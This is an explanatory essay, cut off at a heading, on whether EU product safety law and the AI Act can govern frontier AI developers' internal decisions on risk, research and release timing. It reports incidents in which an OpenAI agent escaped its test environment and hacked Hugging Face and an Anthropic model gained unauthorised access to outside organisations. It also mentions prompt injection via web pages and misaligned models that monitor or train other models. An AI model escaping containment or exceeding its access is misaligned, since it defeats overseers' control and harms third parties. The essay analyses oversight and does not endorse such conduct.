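# Can product safety regulation govern AI developers' internal decisions on risk, research direction and pausing?

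## What product safety law regulates, and the decisions in question

Product safety regulation sets safety requirements for a product and makes its maker show that the product meets them before anyone buys or uses it. Governments apply it to toys, lifts, medical devices, machinery and many other goods. In 2024 the European Union extended it to artificial intelligence with the AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law. Most of the Act's duties begin when a developer brings an AI product to the European market.

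Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many of their most important decisions earlier than that, and in private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others decide for themselves how much risk to accept from a model, what research to fund, and whether and when to release a model. Lawyers, policy researchers and the companies disagree about whether product rules can govern these decisions, and about what should govern them if not.

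### How the model works: a toy

A company that wants to sell a doll in the EU must currently comply with a 2009 directive. A regulation adopted in November 2025 will replace the directive on 1 August 2030 but keeps its basic design. The regulation starts with the required result, which is that toys must not endanger their users or anyone else "when they are used as intended or in a foreseeable way", bearing in mind how children behave. More specific requirements cover mechanical hazards, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. Together, EU law calls the general and specific requirements the essential safety requirements.

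The essential requirements are goals, with little detail on how to reach them. The European Commission (the EU's executive) explains that the technical detail comes from two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A standard can specify, for instance, how hard a tester should pull on a doll's eye to check that a child cannot detach it. Toy makers don't have to follow the standards, but if the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a toy built to it meets the essential requirements the standard covers. Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport* reproduces the article that creates this "presumption of conformity".

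The company then shows that the toy complies, through a procedure called conformity assessment. It may do the check itself, using the harmonised standards, or go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has designated to examine products and issue certificates. The company also draws up a technical file, which it must keep for ten years, and puts the CE mark on the toy. The mark is the company's own declaration that the toy complies and does not mean that a public authority has checked it.

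Public authorities act mostly after the sale, through market surveillance. A maker that has reason to think a toy breaks the rules must correct it, withdraw it (stop further supply) or recall it (get it back from buyers), and must alert the authorities if it presents a risk. National authorities report dangerous goods to one another through an EU alert system called Safety Gate. According to the European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026), the system carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since it began in 2003. Toys made up 16% of the products reported, second to cosmetics (EUbusiness, *Cosmetics the most dangerous products on EU market*, 2026). These numbers may reflect vigilance, but they also mean that thousands of dangerous products got past the earlier steps or skipped them.

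Product safety law regulates products that are placed on the market. A company may display a non-compliant toy at a trade fair, for example, as long as a visible sign states that the toy does not comply and will not be sold until it does. The maker must also design the toy to meet the requirements and have procedures to keep later units compliant, but the purpose of these duties is to make the finished toy comply. The company still decides which toys to invent, how many prototypes to scrap and whether to launch before Christmas.

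### The AI Act on the same pattern

In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as product safety law at its core. The Act shares much of its vocabulary with toy safety law, including harmonised standards, notified bodies, CE marking, withdrawal and recall. Kaminski and Selbst also call it a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law surrounding softer technical standards, and draw attention to the implications of treating AI systems as products rather than bureaucratic processes.

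Unlike toy law, the Act sorts products by risk, because AI systems differ so much in what they can do to people. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, distinguishes four levels. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Most of the product duties apply to the next level, high-risk systems. Some other systems have only transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images as artificial. The large majority of systems fall into the lowest level and have almost no duties.

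Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. It can also be high-risk if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and identifying people remotely by their faces. The developer of a high-risk system, whom the Act calls the "provider", must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

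These requirements are even more open than those for toys. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of training data, which must have "appropriate statistical properties", though the requirements do not specify which properties or how to measure them. Standards are supposed to supply these details. Pouget and Zuhdi doubt that this will be easy, because engineers can check an ordinary machine part by part but can judge a machine-learning system mainly by testing its behaviour, and good test results may not hold in new situations. Providers mostly carry out the assessment themselves. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only the biometric ones can currently involve a notified body.

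Two events trigger the duties. "Placing on the market" means first making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, either to a customer or for the provider's own use in the EU. The consolidated law, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, does not cover research, testing or development before either event, except testing in real-world conditions. How far "own use" covers a model that never leaves its developer is contested.

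### The separate chapter for general-purpose models

The rules described so far depend on knowing what a system is for. A large language model has no single purpose, since the same model can draft a letter, write software or answer questions about chemistry. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk and had no chapter on such models. The Council (the member states' ministers) and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, and Kaminski and Selbst treat that chapter as a departure from the product framework.

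The chapter sorts general-purpose AI models by capability. The upper category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, and most of them have signed the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, which describes how. Toy makers have no comparable duty, but these providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which may be well before anyone can buy it.

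The chapter otherwise has fewer compliance mechanisms than toy law. Conformity assessment and the CE mark apply only to high-risk systems, so a frontier model needs neither. There is also no harmonised standard to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards organisations to write one for general-purpose models, and following the Code of Practice creates no presumption of conformity.

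The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for supervision. In the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers. If those fail, it can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it and require measures against a risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

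### When the rules apply

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The stages changed in 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The legislators gave late standards and late national authorities as the reasons. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management systems (a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products). These are the dates in the amended text:

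| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content from older systems |
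| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same sequence. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into machinery law, while AI in toys, lifts and medical devices stays in that regime.

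The part of the Act that most resembles toy safety law does not apply yet. The postponement changes little for frontier developers, because the chapter on their models has bound them since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

### Three decisions inside the company

Risk tolerance is how much risk a developer will accept from a model once safeguards are in place, and what evidence it requires before going ahead. Developers set out part of this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and at what thresholds they act. A framework may include risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the company considers the remaining risk low enough to proceed. Developers still have to use judgement in borderline cases. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier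 model. It chose to do so because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, although it had not established this.

Research direction is the choice of what to investigate and how much money, staff and computing power to give it. It includes how to divide those resources between making models more capable and making them safer, and whether to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems develop other AI systems. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders had resigned. Neither decision put a product on the market, and testing a model would not have revealed either one.

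Decisions about pace cover when to release a model, whether to delay it, and whether to pause, meaning to halt training or other development for a time. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's planned open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Altman said that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. The company released the model in August. Because a recall like those in toy safety law would have been of little use after release, choosing the release date was itself a safety decision.

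In practice, the three decisions affect one another. A company that tolerates less risk will often release later, and one that automates its research may speed up everything else it does.

### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model or system only within the company that developed it. It often comes before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and said at the release that its own staff had been using the model for programming, customer support, sales and content moderation. Developers do this because employees find faults that formal tests miss, and because the company can use its best model while preparing it for customers. Models that write code well are especially valuable to developers, since much of their own work is programming.

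Developers keep some models in-house for longer, or permanently. A very large model may cost too much to run for millions of customers but still be useful for training smaller ones. When Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it had trained them with the help of a far larger model, Behemoth, which it had not released. A developer may also hold a model back because it considers the model too dangerous for general use or doesn't want competitors to see what the model can do.

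Internal deployment is the hardest case for a law that applies only once a product reaches the market. Unlike a doll that never leaves the workshop, an AI model used inside a company can do damage without being sold. It may have access to source code, computing clusters and the training of its successors, so the damage could come from an error, a theft or misuse.

### Four views

Some lawyers and policy researchers argue that product safety rules already apply to how a developer is run, because a duty to manage a product's risks is also a duty to run the company in a way that controls those risks. Advocates of entity-based regulation want the law to apply to the company itself, based on features such as its spending on AI research, and to cover its activities as a whole. Supporters of corporate governance would leave the decisions to boards and internal reviewers, who can learn of a plan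 while there is still time to change it, and would give them the independence to refuse. Others argue that no company can hold back for long while its rivals continue, so government needs the power to license frontier development or order it to stop.

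## The view that product safety rules already reach inside the developer

EU product law has regulated companies as well as their goods since at least 1990, when the Council adopted standard conformity procedures. Some of these let a manufacturer seek approval for its quality system. A lift company that takes this route must show a notified body its quality objectives, its organisational structure and its managers' powers over design. The body then audits the company at intervals and may visit without warning. These checks cover the company because an inspector can examine only a few lifts, and a safe sample proves little about next year's lifts if the engineers work carelessly.

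People who think product rules can govern a frontier developer apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that tests alone cannot establish that a model is safe, so the law also has to regulate how the developer looks for risks, who decides about them and on what grounds. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents.

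### Risk management and quality management

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add safeguards against the remaining risks and give users information and training. Finally, it must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall.

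That judgement is a decision about risk tolerance, and Article 9 requires the company to make it explicitly. The article also affects pace, because the provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. However, the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, and Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This excludes dangers that arise from competition between developers.

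Article 17 requires a quality management system with at least thirteen written elements. Most concern engineering work, such as design control, testing and data management. Two concern the organisation itself, namely how it manages its resources and what responsibilities managers and other staff have for the other elements. A company therefore has to settle in advance who answers for a design change or a failed test, but it doesn't have to give anyone the power to stop a launch.

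The Act has two conformity routes for checking all this. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. No outsider reviews the decision to accept the residual risk before release. Under Annex VII, a notified body must approve the quality system and the documentation. It may enter the premises where the company develops the system, run its own tests and, if nothing else suffices, examine the trained model. If the notified body finds that the training data fall short, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, which can delay the release.

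For frontier developers, these articles are mainly a precedent. They do not apply yet, and they cover high-risk systems. A general-purpose model is not by itself a high-risk system. If OpenAI sold a tool for sorting job applications, it would have to follow Articles 9 and 17 for that tool, and it could use Annex VI.

### What Article 55 adds

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already binds frontier developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

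The best textual evidence for this view is the duty to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Toy safety law has no counterpart to the inclusion of development, since labour law covers accidents in a toy factory. A recital, which guides courts in reading the Act, also gives accountability and governance processes as examples of how a provider might meet its duties.

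The Act's legal basis is a reason for caution. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the EU has only the powers its treaties confer and that the Act rests on the power to regulate the internal market. A duty covering work on a model that nobody in the EU could ever buy would fit poorly with that basis, although they also observe that the EU has used its market powers increasingly broadly.

### The Code of Practice

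The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns Article 55's four duties into ten commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office how they do so. A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its simplest way of showing compliance.

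The commitments begin with a safety framework. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy. The framework must state when the company will run lighter tests, for instance after a certain amount of training computation. It must also forecast when the company's models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached, and describe how outside advice, including from governments, influences decisions on development and release.

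The tiers are levels of risk that the company defines in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any its models have reached. The company then sets its risk acceptance criteria and adds a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

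The fourth commitment is the closest the Code comes to a duty to pause. A signatory may proceed with development, release and use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or may soon become so, it must act, for example by restricting use, withdrawing the model or strengthening its safeguards, and then reassess the risks. Since the rule covers development, it could in principle require a company to interrupt training.

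Another commitment concerns the organisation of the company. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists an allocation of roles that satisfies the Code:

- A board committee or an independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- Senior executives, such as the head of research, are responsible for the risks their own work creates.
- An executive outside that work, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
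- An internal audit head or similar person checks the arrangements and reports to the board.

The management bodies must make sure the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research was voluntary. The Code now requires enough computing power for managing systemic risk, though it sets no minimum and this purpose is narrower than safety research in general.

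The provisions on risk culture are unusually specific for product regulation. Staff must be able to challenge decisions, and risk specialists should have no incentive to underestimate or exaggerate a danger. Companies can survey staff to find out whether they know the risks and how to raise concerns. Companies may not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities in good faith.

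The Code also requires the company to have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. What counts as qualified and independent is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the AI Office held on the subject.

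Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out its reasons for proceeding and the circumstances in which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must also describe in general terms the techniques and resources the company plans to use for model development over the next six months, including its use of other AI systems. The AI Office learns something about the company's research direction, particularly on automated AI research, but the company does not need approval for those plans.

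### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is the percentage limit or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission can also fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. Before it orders measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider. During the dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, such as keeping a dangerous model in a more secure testing environment, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

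The Commission's strongest orders (restriction, withdrawal and recall) all concern a model's availability on the market. The Act does not list an order to stop training or to end a model's use inside the company. The Commission would have to present such an order as a measure to mitigate a systemic risk, and would first need an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators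 and how they monitor use after release. Some leading companies received no request at that stage because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

A harder test followed in October. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

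The European Commission confirmed the requests in November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the two companies about every case in which a model broke containment and whether the EU was affected. It had also asked what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

The Commission is asking these questions about a company's internal testing under a law built on product safety, which is better evidence for the view than any wording in the Code. The law is also most open to challenge here, because lawyers in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If the lawyers are right, the companies' cooperation on this subject is more voluntary than required.

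The only enforcement the Commission has made public is requests for information. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the power to recall models "in extreme cases", but the Commission has not announced a recall or a fine under Article 55. The AI Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

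### A model crosses a risk tier

Suppose a company has signed the Code and plans to release a model in four weeks. Its framework includes a tier for biological weapons, which a model reaches if it can substantially help a person with basic scientific training to make one. None of the company's earlier models reached this tier. In the last round of tests, the new model scores just above the threshold. The table shows what the Code then requires and where the company uses its own judgement.

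| Step | What the company must do | What it judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test result | Extend its assessment if the result warrants it | Whether the score is reliable and whether to repeat the test |
| 2. Full risk assessment | Work out how someone could misuse the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be | Which scenarios to study, and whether to estimate in numbers or in words |
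| 3. Acceptance | Compare the risk with its acceptance criteria, including a safety margin | The criteria, the size of the margin and the verdict |
| 4. If the risk is unacceptable | Hold the release, reduce the risk and repeat the assessment | Whether to add safeguards, retrain the model, limit access or give up the release |
| 5. Outside evaluation | Engage independent evaluators, or justify not doing so | Whom to choose, and whether an exception applies |
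| 6. The decision to release | Follow the division of responsibilities in its framework | Who has the final say |
| 7. Model Report | Give the AI Office its reasons for proceeding by the release date, or an interim report if it obtains a 15-day extension | How to justify the decision |
| 8. After release | Monitor the model, report serious incidents and update the report after material changes | Which changes are material |

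Crossing the tier triggers the safeguards that the framework prescribes for it, but does not by itself block the release. If the company considers those safeguards sufficient, it can keep to its date. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4. A company could also revise the tier without the AI Office's consent, though it would have to explain the change and send the Office the new framework within five business days.

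The provider also does not need approval to release a model. A notified body under Annex VII can refuse a certificate, whereas the AI Office may receive the Model Report on the day the model is released. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that, after release, providers themselves decide which changes are material enough to require a new assessment. Carey (2025) objects more generally in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act lets private companies define the systemic risks they are supposed to control. Whether a company's own criteria can constrain it is a separate dispute.

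The company's discretion at each step is limited, however, because it has to use state-of-the-art methods, record its key decisions and produce the records if the AI Office requests them. If its own risk officer had found the risk unacceptable and management released the model anyway, the Commission could build much of its case from those records. The rules therefore work better against a company that ignores its own procedures than against one that carefully follows weak ones, because in the second case the Commission would have to show that the procedures themselves fall short of Article 55.

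### Product liability

Product liability applies after harm has happened and lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. In many American states, a person who alleges a design defect must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. The court may then hear which alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them, and the claimant can obtain internal documents as evidence.

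Such a case can extend to decisions about how quickly to release a product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had moved up the release of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google and had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Although unproven, the allegation shows how a release date can become part of a dispute about a product's design.

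A 2024 EU directive on product liability replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was negligent. The court examines whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a developer cannot escape liability by showing that its managers took care.

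Internal decisions still matter as evidence. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A breach of the high-risk rules could therefore count against a developer both with the regulator and in court. It is uncertain whether courts will treat Article 55 as this type of requirement. A developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates to a model after release.

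The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses or harm to society at large. A developer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. Successful claimants cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay, which weakens the deterrent against the largest disasters. The directive also exempts a company that has not placed the product on the market or put it into service. Someone harmed by an unreleased model might therefore have to sue under ordinary negligence law and prove that the developer was at fault.

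## The view that the company, not the product, should be regulated

Product liability and the Commission's strongest powers depend on a model reaching the market. Advocates of entity-based regulation think that stricter product rules would not close this gap, and that the law should regulate the company instead.

The case for regulating the company rests partly on a criticism of product rules that Kwon and Casper set out in detail in January 2026. They compared the EU rules with three American laws and bills on frontier AI and found that all of them had inherited assumptions from product regulation that do not hold inside a company.

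### Assumptions that fail inside the company

Product rules assume that development ends before use begins. A toy company, for example, finishes a doll, tests it and then sells it. But when an AI developer uses a model to write code for its next model, that work is both ordinary use and research. Staff may try the model on a few experiments, then give it access to more systems, and eventually depend on it. No single day marks the start of deployment, so a duty to assess the model before deployment has no clear deadline.

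The rules also assume that a product stays the same long enough for an assessment to remain valid. Customers who build software around a model push developers to keep versions stable, but developers don't face that pressure when they use a model inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January, after which staff retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed important enough to report. Staff can also copy an assessed model into several variants that develop separately, or link it to other models in ways that nobody has assessed.

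Finally, the rules rely on the market to alert regulators to problems. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, and researchers, journalists and competitors examine it. A model that only employees use gets none of this outside attention. Regulators may then not know that a company has a powerful model, and they can't demand details about it until they do. A 2025 US Senate bill, for example, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know which company to ask.

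Kwon and Casper think lawmakers could extend existing rules without regulating the whole company, for instance by imposing duties once a company relies on a model for important work, or by requiring continuous records of changes to it. Regulators would still have to find each model and follow its changes, whereas the companies are few and easy to find.

### The argument over compute thresholds

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for starting with the companies. They argue largely against compute thresholds such as the AI Act's 10^25 training operations. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10^26.

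Supporters of SB 1047 chose the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often need such proxies, but think this one gets worse with time. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024 alongside the larger o1. It outperformed many of the largest models at mathematics and programming, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason before answering, so their performance also depended on inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question.

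Later work supports the point about inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) observes that the AI Act's threshold ignores inference compute. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can try many answers or reason for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that no single benchmark score, measured under one set of inference conditions, fully describes what a frontier model can do. This is also a problem for laws that use test scores as thresholds.

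A fixed threshold can also cover too much as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Lawmakers would also have to decide what computation counts toward a training compute threshold. Companies use models to generate training data for other models, training runs crash and restart, and some experiments fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case is automated AI research, in which a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design and the company uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers could cover the second model because of its origin, but would then have to decide whether to cover a third model that the second one helped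 design.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer some of these objections. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that developers count all the computation a project uses, including discarded attempts, but exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that training compute still tracks capability, because models trained with more compute usually perform better at equal inference compute. They also consider a training compute threshold hard to evade and clear enough for most companies to know whether a law covers them. They concede that any fixed number goes out of date and want the law to require regular updates. The Center for Data Innovation also wants the definition of a frontier model to evolve, and notes that the AI Act already lets the Commission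 change its thresholds.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, takes a middle position. It treats training compute as an easy first filter for finding models or companies that may need more scrutiny, because developers can estimate compute before training begins but can measure a model's capabilities only later. It advises against using compute alone.

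The o1-mini example shows that a law applied model by model can leave out a capable model, but this is not enough to support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. A law covering every developer that had trained at least one model above the threshold could have applied to OpenAI as a company, and therefore to o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this combination of a model threshold and company-level regulation and call it a sensible intermediate step. California has since adopted a version of it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

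Lawmakers could instead make dangerous capabilities the trigger for regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for them. Arnold and Bernardo propose using compute as a first filter and then testing capabilities. This would weaken the incentive not to look, provided that companies above the compute threshold had to run the tests.

### Risks that belong to no model

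Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about what the law should cover is stronger than their argument about thresholds. They give three examples of dangers that do not come from the properties of any model:

- A developer guards a powerful new training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own models.
- A developer fails to vet an employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its work safe.
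- A developer quietly abolishes an internal rule meant to prevent such failures.

Tests of the company's models would reveal none of these. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to protect a model and its physical infrastructure, which does not cover the theft of a training method. The Code of Practice comes closer to covering the third case, since it requires a company to send the AI Office any change to its safety framework.

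Other risks arise from combinations of models. A company might have a very capable AI agent that lacks information about making biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass an assessment on its own, but the two could be dangerous together. The same may be true of a hundred small models that divide a task among themselves.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American law regulates drugs mainly one by one. Developing a drug takes years, the process changes little from year to year, and once a pill has left the factory, the company's conduct can rarely make it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Many American banking rules therefore depend on features of the bank, such as its size.

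A frontier developer resembles a bank in this respect. It keeps changing its systems, while users look for ways around the safeguards and attackers hide instructions in web pages that AI agents read. A fault can also spread, because a company may use a model with bad aims to train other models or to watch for intruders. However, the comparison fits best when a developer runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model is more like a pill, since the developer cannot change or withdraw the copies people download. The comparison also does not show how well bank supervisors control managers' decisions.

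### Which companies, and which duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The law would count research on models trained on large and varied data with the aim of general abilities comparable to those of a typical person. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

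Other proposals use different criteria to decide which companies to regulate. A bill in Michigan would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on any single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, prefers a revenue threshold in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. Such a threshold would protect young companies from the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt a laboratory that spends billions on research before it has anything to sell, and product rules overlook that kind of company too.

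Spending would determine only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without endorsing any. The last column of the table applies these duties to the decisions on risk, research and pace.

| Type of duty | What a developer might have to do | Effect on its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report on its riskiest training, testing and internal uses, and on dangerous capabilities it may have found | The company decides as before, but others learn more about the risks |
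| Risk management | Write procedures for new kinds of risk and follow them | Managers have to settle some questions about risk in advance |
| Internal organisation | Appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or engage independent auditors for the riskiest decisions | Someone outside the product teams can challenge a release or a research plan |
| Supervision like that of nuclear plants | Obtain a licence for each site, admit inspectors continuously, and vet and train staff | The regulator can delay or stop the work |

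A law that regulated AI companies but required only disclosure would still let them set their own risk tolerance, research direction and release dates. The Code of Practice is based on product law, yet it already requires more than disclosure from its signatories. For these decisions, the duties a law imposes therefore matter more than whether it regulates products or companies. Unlike product law, however, a company-level law can apply any of these duties to work that never leads to a product.

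### Reporting without defining a "new model"

A law that requires a report on every new model has to define "new model". Developers often make one by training an existing model further, combining several models, or adding software that gives a model tools and memory. If every small change counts, the company will have to report constantly, but if only certain changes count, lawmakers must predict which ones will matter and may get it wrong.

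Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the definition by requiring the company to report at fixed intervals. It would state whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and which tests it had run. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to create a substantial risk of severe harm. The duty would be the same whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new way of training.

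They treat model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave, in a similar way. The company would need up-to-date specs covering every model it offers the public. It could write one spec for all of them or separate specs for different groups of models, and the law would not have to define where one model ends and another begins.

This would help with the system that changes gradually between January and March. The next regular report would have to cover any major new abilities the company had found, even if each change had been trivial. Between reports, the company would still judge which decisions were "major", much as developers now judge which changes are "material" under the Code. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that detecting and measuring new capabilities would remain difficult. A company could not avoid reporting altogether by calling every change minor, but it could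 still report late or test too little.

### Evasion by splitting companies

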